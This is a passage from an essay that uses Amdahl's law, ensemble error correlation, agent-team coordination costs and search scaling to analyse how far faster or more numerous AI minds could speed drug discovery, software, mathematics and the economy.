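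The development of the psoriasis drug zasocitinib resembles the ten-year programme in the example. Its developers began designing it with computer simulations around 2016, it outperformed an approved drug in a final-stage trial in June 2026, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. The whole process would take about eleven years, even though biologists already knew that the protein it acts on was a good target. People dispute whether AI discovered the drug, because its design relied heavily on simulated physics.

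AI has sped up the early stages of drug discovery. Scientific Computing's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* reports that finding a candidate molecule used to take years and can now take months. But as of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in a leading journal in the field, calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited".

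*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the historical average. About 40% passed Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work. That is similar to the rate for other drugs, though the sample was small. AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but there is little evidence so far that it is better than people at predicting which ones will work.

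The second kind of knowledge would be worth more. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25–30% pass Phase III, so roughly 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three. Raising the Phase I rate to 85% would increase that to just under 8. Doubling the Phase II rate would increase it to nearly 13, and companies would spend fewer years testing drugs that don't work.

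Lack of data is one obstacle. An article in the Timmerman Report, by the same researchers as the 2026 review, argues that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, succeeded in a field whose data suited AI unusually well. The data are much poorer for most of the questions that decide whether a drug helps a patient.

Investors point to other obstacles too. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes one who wants regulatory reform and more data on cells. Another, Bijan Salehizadeh, blames the labour of running a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites, which includes negotiating with each hospital, enrolling patients and monitoring the results. He doubts that AI will help much with this, but he may be too pessimistic, since much of it is office work. In *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Fortune, 2025), a pharmacologist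 says that the ten-year process is deliberately slow, to make sure that drugs are safe and effective.

So far, drug development has fit Amdahl's law well, since designing molecules faster has done little to shorten the whole process. This doesn't refute Amodei, who was writing about machines that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new methods. Drugs that finish their trials in 2026 were started with much weaker tools. The evidence for his optimism will have to come from Phase II trials, where a machine that really understood disease would raise the success rate.

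### Software

Programming should gain far more from fast thinking, since nothing has to grow and a computer can test most changes within minutes. The best-documented example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner isn't a neutral source, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the new code is public and in use. The programmer Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

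Cutting the job from a year to 11 days made it 33 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the machine could speed up at least 97% of the year's work. Part of the gain came from running up to 64 copies of Claude at once.

Getting the code to work took longer than writing it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely reports that the translation took about two days, but nothing worked yet. Fixing some 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling took another 12 hours, and getting it to pass its tests took about five days. Bun already had tens of thousands of tests, which make over a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. Gergely thinks that such a port needs very thorough tests, an engineer who knows the code well and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will go.

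Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May but did not yet trust it enough to release it. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks later. If a translation by hand had needed the same 14 weeks of checking, the whole job would have taken 463 days, compared with 109 with AI. That makes the whole job about four times faster, rather than the 33 times for the translation alone. The factor of four is probably too low, because the release also contained a lot of unrelated work. Claude Code was already using the new version on 17 June, and counting only up to that date gives a factor of nine. The port introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team has fixed.

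Few projects have tests as good as Bun's. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

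Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of that work, using the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when it can't do so at all. When the elasticity is 0.5, their formula for a single stage is the same as Amdahl's law, with *p* standing for how strongly the stage's output depends on the code it receives. The stage's output can then grow by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which lowers that limit to its cube root. If *p* is 0.9, the limit falls from 10 to about 2.2.

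The limit is lower than under Amdahl's law because the formula from Demirer and colleagues holds the hours of human work at later stages fixed, so the same reviewers have to handle the extra code in the same hours. Under Amdahl's law, people can spend the time they save on the remaining steps. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would also shift some of their time to later stages, so the true limit may be higher than their formula implies.

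The bottleneck can also move as the tools improve. Autocomplete helps only with writing code and raised releases by just 10%. Later agents could also prepare whole changes for review, and the total gain reached 30%. In the Bun port, Sumner had other copies of Claude review the code and relied on the tests to catch most of what they missed, which left much less work for people.

More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The researchers could not determine which, and they left out software that companies write for their own use, which can have users from its first day.

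## Working in many copies

The Bun port was fast partly because many copies of Claude worked on it at once. Noahpinion compares being able to add such workers at will to finding a way to make more land in any city, because birth rates have until now limited the supply of minds.

In principle, running more copies of a mind is never better than speeding it up by the same factor. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a mind ten times as fast could do the work of ten copies in turn, without the overhead of communicating. It could even try different approaches one after another, where a varied group would try them at the same time. But buying ten times as many chips is much easier than making one chip ten times as fast, so extra computing power mostly means more copies.

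Some jobs split fully into independent parts. A thousand copies can translate a thousand letters in the time one copy needs for the longest letter. The gain is harder to estimate when all the copies work on the same question, or when each needs another's results before it can start.

### Many attempts with a verifier

A verifier is a quick and reliable test of whether a proposed answer is right. For instance, it may be very hard to find two numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number, but a computer can check a proposed pair immediately. With a verifier, only one copy has to succeed, and the failed attempts use up only computing time.

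If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% with 100 independent attempts and 99% with 500.

The formula requires the value of *p* for each problem, and using an average over many problems can be badly misleading. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested an OpenAI model on 50 olympiad-level maths problems, where a single attempt was right 69% of the time. If *p* had been 69% for every problem, 20 attempts would all have failed on fewer than one problem in ten billion. The competition's organisers found that the model solved only about 45 of the 50 with 20 attempts at each, and about 49 with 100. It solved some problems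 nearly every time and others hardly ever, and extra copies helped only with the second group.

Research mathematics is an extreme case of this. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed to prove it but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude set about 60 sub-agents (吕, 2026, *Anthropic没能证明黎曼猜想，但60个子智能体破了科研纪录*) to work for a day and a half, and only two of them found the key idea. It did not matter that the others missed the idea, because a computer could check the finished proof.

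In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

Running more copies doesn't make an imperfect test more reliable. If 1% of attempts at a task are right, and a test passes all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that pass. About half of the answers that pass would be wrong, however many copies ran. The rarer right answers are, the stricter the test has to be, and few fields have a test as strict as a proof checker. Even Bun's million checks missed 19 known errors.

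### Many opinions without a verifier

Copies can pool their estimates of things nobody can check yet, such as whether a job applicant will do well or what a bridge will finally cost. Pooling helps less if the copies make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* copies each make an estimate whose error has variance *v* (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances of size *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of size *rv*, and divides the total by *n*². This simplifies to

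*v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. If the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), 100 copies cut the variance to a hundredth and the typical error to a tenth. If *r* is 0.5, ten copies cut the variance to 0.55*v*, and even an unlimited number of copies would only halve it, which reduces the typical error by 29%.

Copies of one model share errors because they learned the same things from the same data. A little randomness in choosing words leads them to reason differently, but if the model has learned a popular myth, every copy has learned it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had models answer each question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers were the same. For two versions of the Qwen3 model, wrong answers to ten-option questions matched 75–77% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about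 60% of the time without it. Wrong answers spread evenly over the nine wrong options would have matched 11% of the time.

Reasoning also made the models right more often, so the agreement did harm on fewer questions, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled. Wrong answers also scatter more when there is no list of options. On one set of competition mathematics problems, wrong answers matched only 19–26% of the time with reasoning on, which makes it easier for the right answer to win a vote. The negative correlation that Nitarach reports between errors on the olympiad problems is an artefact, because the formula used for each problem always gives −1/(*N* − 1) for *N* attempts, however many were right.

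Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote of 101 copies has only about a 2% chance of being right. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a mild case. A majority vote of three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, below the 78.5% of a single run, because the runs tended to misread the same scenes in the same way.

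Mixing different models helps less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With an average correlation of *r*, *n* judges are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the shared errors may be disagreements with the majority rather than mistakes.

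In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't mean that the group knew the answers, because on a test with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more of their errors in common. Weak members can also worsen a group's results, as when a team of 274 forecasting bots did worse than the ten best of them.

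Some figures exaggerate how alike the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1–0.3 among people. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7. Part of the correlation therefore comes from error that no forecaster could avoid. The human figure also comes from earlier research on other questions.

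Giving each copy different evidence, such as a different archive to read or a different witness to question, can lower *r*. Telling copies to think differently seems to do little. Nitarach divided the eight attempts at each olympiad problem among up to four strategies, and the scores stayed between 38 and 40, compared with an average of 39.3 when all eight used the same instructions. A smaller model's score fell from 31 with eight attempts to 26 with 32, because the competition's five-hour limit left less time for each attempt.

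### Teams of agents

When one step needs the result of another, extra copies have to wait. If a job has ten steps that must be done in order, ten copies will finish it no sooner than one. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the number of copies in place of the speed of thought, but a team also has to spend time coordinating.

This cost can make a large team slower than a small one. If a 100-hour job divides evenly, but every agent must spend 15 minutes with each of the others, *n* agents will need

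100/*n* + 0.25(*n* − 1) hours.

One agent takes 100 hours and 20 agents take just under 10, but 100 agents take nearly 26, almost all of it in meetings.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63%, because the team's members could examine regulatory filings, news and other sources in parallel. On a planning task based on the video game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams only 17–35%.

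The Minecraft task shows how dividing work among agents can go wrong. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up effort that the task needed.

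Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total amount of computing power as the single agent, so each team member could take fewer steps. A team with plenty of computing power might lose less. They also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but in their own results one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

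The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, but the team's total kept rising with every agent added. Wu and colleagues then routed most messages through a coordinator. The resulting applications were about as good as those of rival systems and cost about as much, but they took longer to build.

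Agents can also avoid all those conversations by sharing a record. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had first completed in September. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, but each agent needs only one connection to the database. Formal proofs suit large teams because a computer checks every intermediate result, so an agent can build on another's work without having to trust it.

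Human science is a much longer experiment in adding minds to a problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made and that each experiment in the field was harder than the last. Sharing memories directly would help copies a great deal in keeping up with each other's work, but much less with experiments that keep getting harder. The estimate is doubtful, because people who list great advances may choose a similar number from every period, however much scientists achieved.

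### When intelligence is plentiful and everything else is not

Even a perfectly organised team of copies can't lay bricks. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model what this means for a whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people or machines can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs bodies, machines or someone in the room. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Total output is

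*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

- *P* is the output of the physical sector and *I* that of the intelligence sector.
- *τ* is the weight of the physical sector, between 0 and 1.
- *ρ* describes how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − *ρ*).

If *ρ* is negative, the two sectors are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. As *I* grows, *I*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and output approaches *τ*^(1/*ρ*) × *P*, so further increases in intelligence eventually add little. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. If *ρ* is positive, *I*^*ρ* keeps growing and output has no limit.

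Their baseline elasticity is 0.6, which makes *ρ* equal to −2/3, and their baseline *τ* is 0.2. They also try an elasticity of 1.33, or *ρ* = 0.25. If *P* stays at 1 and *I* starts at 1, output grows as follows:

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output if *ρ* = −2/3 | Output if *ρ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Limit | 11.2 | none |

The effect can be large even if it saturates, since an economy that grew elevenfold would be unrecognisable. The limit is also very uncertain. Kording and Marinescu chose the value of *τ* for illustration, and raising it to 0.35, the highest value they try, lowers the limit to 4.8.

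In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording explains the idea with baseball. Even an infinitely clever brain would not let a player reach every ball, because some are too far away and an arm moves only so fast. The example is convincing for a single body, but it doesn't establish the value of *ρ* for an economy, which Kording says nobody is measuring. The baseline figure comes from research on how easily American manufacturers replace workers with equipment. It assumes that equipment resembles the physical sector and workers resemble the intelligence sector.

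The value of *ρ* could also change. When a video call replaces a visit to a clinic, intelligence work replaces a physical service, and if this became common enough, *ρ* could turn positive. Output could then grow without limit, but workers might lose out for a time. In Kording and Marinescu's simulations, easier substitution makes wages fall further as intelligence work nears full automation.

Robots would relax the limit in another way, by increasing *P*. In this model, doubling both *P* and *I* doubles output, so output doesn't saturate if the physical sector keeps pace. Kording and Marinescu doubt that it will. They report that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so the price halved roughly every 13 years, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. A reader of Kording's essay objects that a lack of intelligence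 may hold robots back more than a lack of good hardware does. If so, better AI would speed up robotics too, and past robot prices would be a poor guide to future ones.

Kording and Marinescu reply to such worries by moving the boundary between the two sectors. If robots take over most physical work, they would put whatever still needs people in one sector and everything else in the other, and the same formula would apply. But a limit set by the few jobs that only people can do might be far higher than one set by all physical work.

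The model also holds fixed how much the physical sector can produce with a given number of workers and machines. This leaves out inventions that make factories more productive, which are much of what people hope for from a superintelligence.

Noah Smith expects this kind of gain from pooling unwritten know-how like Zeiss's, even if no copy is ever smarter than a person. In Noahpinion, he also gives the example of refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades collecting small tricks for refining them cheaply, and foreign rivals can't match them quickly. Smith imagines an American refinery that records everything with sensors, smart glasses and gloves. AI could combine the recordings, suggest many small changes, keep the ones that work and repeat the process. An ordinary engineer could judge any one of these changes, but nobody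 could watch every worker and valve at once.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, such know-how would increase *P* without any new workers or equipment. The limit on output is proportional to *P*, so getting 20% more from the same plants would raise the limit by 20%. Copying intelligence would raise output too, by increasing *I*. Smith adds that the owners of data centres and robots could keep reinvesting their profits in more of both.

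Smith's refinery is hypothetical, and progress in real ones would face other limits. Each change needs a trial on real equipment, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. Once every refiner has caught up with the best one, further progress depends on finding methods that nobody knows yet. Firms may also be unwilling to pool what they know, since secret know-how often keeps them ahead. Smith warns that a firm has less reason to develop new methods if rivals can quickly learn them.

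## Thinking about a question for longer

Extra computing power can also go into a single line of thought. A machine's owner can let one copy think for a thousand hours instead of running a thousand copies for an hour each. Thinking longer can improve an answer by producing more options, following the consequences of each further, and catching mistakes.

All of these bring smaller gains the longer they continue. Suppose that the quality of someone's ideas follows a bell curve, and that they can tell which idea is best. On average, the best of ten ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so the last 900 ideas add less than half as much as the first ten.

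The time needed to look ahead grows very quickly with the number of steps. In a game with 30 possible moves at every turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million sequences of six. A player who examines them all needs 30 times as long to see one move further. Repeated checking for mistakes also becomes less useful, because each check leaves fewer to find. If a report has 20 mistakes and every check catches half of those that remain, the first check finds ten and the fourth about one.

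Another step of thought is therefore worthwhile only if its expected improvement outweighs the time and effort it takes. The expected improvement is the chance that the step changes the decision, multiplied by how much better the new decision would be. A traveller choosing between two nearly identical hotels could easily change their mind, but would gain hardly anything. If one hotel is obviously far better, more thought is unlikely to change the choice. Thinking for longer helps most when one option is much better but it is hard to tell which.

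### Choosing between two options

Sometimes it is best to stop thinking almost immediately. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how much people gain by imagining more possible outcomes. They call each imagined outcome a sample and assume that more likely outcomes come to mind more often. For example, a driver heading for the airport might picture one possible state of the traffic and choose the bridge or the tunnel based on it.

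People seem to make many decisions like this. In one experiment, researchers asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers varied about as much as they would if each person had thought of only a few cakes.

Suppose the bridge is faster on 70% of days and the tunnel on the other 30%. A driver who picks the bridge with probability *q* is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4*q*, as in the earlier example of the forecaster. With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and the driver is right 58% of the time. With three samples, the driver goes with the majority, which favours the bridge with probability

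0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

That raises the success rate to 61%, still well below the ceiling of 70%.

| Samples | Right when the better option wins 70% of the time | Right on average over many different choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 75% |

For the last column, the better option's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. The first sample then provides two thirds of the greatest possible improvement over guessing. Extra samples help most when the better option's chance of winning is around 70%. Even perfect thought does little better than a guess when the two options are almost equally good, and a single sample usually finds the better option when it nearly always wins.

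Samples also take time. Suppose that imagining one takes a second, carrying out a decision takes ten seconds, and each right decision earns a dollar. In 1,100 seconds, a person who guesses can make 110 decisions and earn $55. A person who takes one sample before each decision can make 100 and earn $67, while someone who takes three samples can make about 85 and earn $59. A machine that thought perfectly and instantly would earn about $82, only 24% more than the person who takes one sample.

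The best amount of thought depends on the stakes. If a choice is worth a million dollars, going from one sample to three is worth about $33,000 on average, which easily justifies two more seconds. A fast machine can take many more samples for each decision than a person can.

This calculation assumes that the driver already knows the options and has a correct sense of the odds, but deliberation can change both. With another minute's thought, the driver might remember that the bridge is closed on Sundays or realise that the train would be quicker. *One and Done?* therefore gives good reason to expect little benefit from thinking longer about familiar choices, but much less reason to expect this when nobody has thought of the best option.

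### Searching further in games

In board games, extra thought keeps improving play for much longer. The position on the board contains everything a player needs to know, and there are far too many continuations to examine them all. *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9*, from rebel13.nl, reports 1,000 fast games between two copies of the chess program, one with twice as much time as the other. The copy with more time scored 65.1%, equivalent to a lead of 109 Elo points.

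The gain is similar in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play it on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ten times as much computing in training raised a network's rating by about 500 points, or 150 per doubling. A network with a tenth of the training played equally well if it searched about 15 times as much during a game. Doubling the search therefore adds about 128 points, enough to win about two thirds of games against a previously equal opponent.

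Jones compares this with a simple contest. Each player draws as many random numbers as its computing power allows, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has two thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. This is true whether the players draw two numbers and one, or two million and one million. By the millionth draw, a player's best number is hardly improving, but it only has to be slightly higher than the opponent's.

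Even with a steady gain per doubling, each extra 500 points requires about 15 times as much search as the last. Jones also found that the benefit of longer search eventually levels off for any one network, so search can't replace training indefinitely.

No further gain is possible once play is perfect, and the room for improvement before that point depends on the game. On a 9×9 board, Jones's networks could reach perfect play after about three hours of training on a single graphics card. Adding one row and one column to the board widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points and multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found the same steady gains up to perfect play in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

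In chess, draws make the gains from longer thinking flatten sooner. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, programs draw 31.0% of games when they have four minutes for 40 moves and 37.2% when they have 40 minutes. In a 2016 forum thread, *Doubling of time control*, contributors extrapolated from tests on the program Komodo. They estimated that at a rating of 3,700–3,800, giving Komodo twice as much time as an identical copy would gain it nothing, and every game would end in a draw.

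Draws can hide a large difference in quality. In the Stockfish match, 55% of games were draws, and the copy with more time won about 376 games and lost about 74, a ratio of about five to one. If it had kept that ratio but drawn 90% of its games, its score would have fallen to 53.4% and its lead to 23 Elo points. In another forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a contributor who tested the program Gaviota reports that the gain per doubling shrinks much less when draws are excluded. A program that thinks longer may still find better moves, but they earn no extra points if its opponent never makes a losing mistake.

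People make many losing mistakes at chess, so engines have long searched deeper than they need to beat us. Stockfish's developers write that the gap is now almost impossible to measure, because a person would have to play until they had at least a handful of wins and draws.

### Mathematical proof

Outside games, the best evidence that thinking for longer helps comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Solutions to 32 of the top 100 appeared in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than appeared from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

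The exact count depends on the list. Ranking by mentions favours famous problems, which are not always the most important ones. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead uses language models to compare the importance of problems in pairs. Lists can also record solutions late. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier. These are reasons to treat the number 32 as approximate, but they could hardly explain an annual rate 16 times the previous record.

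A count of solved problems also doesn't measure how much anyone has learned. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but that most would teach us nothing. He warns that good problems are becoming scarce. If he is right, the count could fall in future years even while the machines keep improving.

The wave included 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them, so large teams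 of copies explain little of this success. An earlier batch of ten problems cost about $2,000, according to an OpenAI estimate quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The length of thought can't be the whole explanation either. At Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed, three hours of machine thought equals 30 to 300 hours of a person's, or at most about two months of full-time work. Perhaps nobody had spent two months on some of the obscure problems. But mathematicians had spent far longer on the famous ones, so the model must also have known more, chosen better ideas or wasted less effort.

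The hardest problems may still need much more time. One of the October results was a 199-page step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Alpöge proved in full the following month. OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce this step, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

Proof benefits from long thought partly because the definitions and axioms already contain all the information a mathematician needs, so there are no experiments to wait for or missing facts to look up. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes how researchers spend many hours on a problem working through examples, guessing at intermediate results, and trying to prove those guesses to find out why they are wrong. A machine can do all of this by computation alone.

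Mathematicians can also check each step of a proof. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a machine gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't detect its mistakes, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If it can check every step and repeat the ones that fail, it needs only about 1,010 attempts on average. Long chains of reasoning about a war or a marriage have no such test, so mistakes accumulate and a longer chain may be worse than a short one.

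For some problems, a solution is easy to check even without a proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects open problems for which a program can test any proposed solution. One is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. The program can test a grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

Only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures are evidence against what critics sometimes suggest, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by trying many cases, without a long argument.

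In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a method for a common calculation that is faster in theory, but he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He is confident that some of the ideas will have practical value once people understand them.

### Problems that grow exponentially

A common argument against powerful AI is that many problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so that even an enormous advantage in thought buys very little. The writer Gwern sets out the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, roughly as follows:

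1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to classes of problem that become dramatically harder with size.
2. Any agent can therefore solve only small versions of them.
3. The best agent can solve versions only slightly larger than others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger version brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

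The standard example is a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a number of cities. For 20 cities there are about 61 million billion possible routes, and a computer that tries a billion every second needs almost two years to check them all. A computer a million times as fast needs a minute, but in two years it could check every route for at most 24 cities.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, points out that simulating molecules on computers is still difficult, even though a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did when chemists began doing so in the 1950s.

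Gwern replies that hardly anyone needs to try every route. The figures for the salesman describe one crude method, and better methods can rule out most routes without examining them. With such methods, people have found the shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities. They can handle many more if a nearly perfect answer is enough. By 2007, they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

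Good approximations make a hard problem manageable for machines, which is a good answer to the claim that hard problems defeat every reasoner. But they can also leave a superintelligence very little room to improve on existing methods. If an existing travelling salesman tour is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, no mind can shorten it by more than that.

Some problems have no useful approximate answer. Someone who wants to break a code by finding the two factors of a huge number gets nothing from numbers that are almost right. Even then, as Gwern points out, it may be possible to change the problem. American intelligence agencies have read protected messages without solving the mathematics, by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and planting flaws in software. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can find its way if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. Finding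 such a workaround may also take a lot of thought, but we can't infer how much from the exponential difficulty of the original problem.

Naam also applies the argument to AI that designs better AI. Suppose the effort needed to create a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could put in twice the effort, but the AI it created would be only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and so about 70% as intelligent as its designer. Gwern objects that the designer could simply copy itself and get 100%. A more sensible version of Naam's claim is that each improvement takes more computing power than the last, and Gwern accepts that this may well be true. But an AI would still keep improving for as long as it could obtain and pay for more computers.

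Gwern's other main reply is that small advantages can decide contests. His example is a match between the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358, and the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882. Komodo's expected score in each game is 94%, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This treats the expected score as the chance of winning and ignores draws, but the mistake hardly matters, because if the 94% came from 88% wins and 12% draws, Carlsen could never win a match.

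The same can happen in business. Gwern notes that shipping companies often keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so a company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals. It could cut its prices, win their customers and invest the proceeds in further improvements. The benefit to everyone else would be much smaller, because once every company planned its routes equally well, the industry would have saved only that 1–2%.

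## Weighing more variables and knowing more subjects

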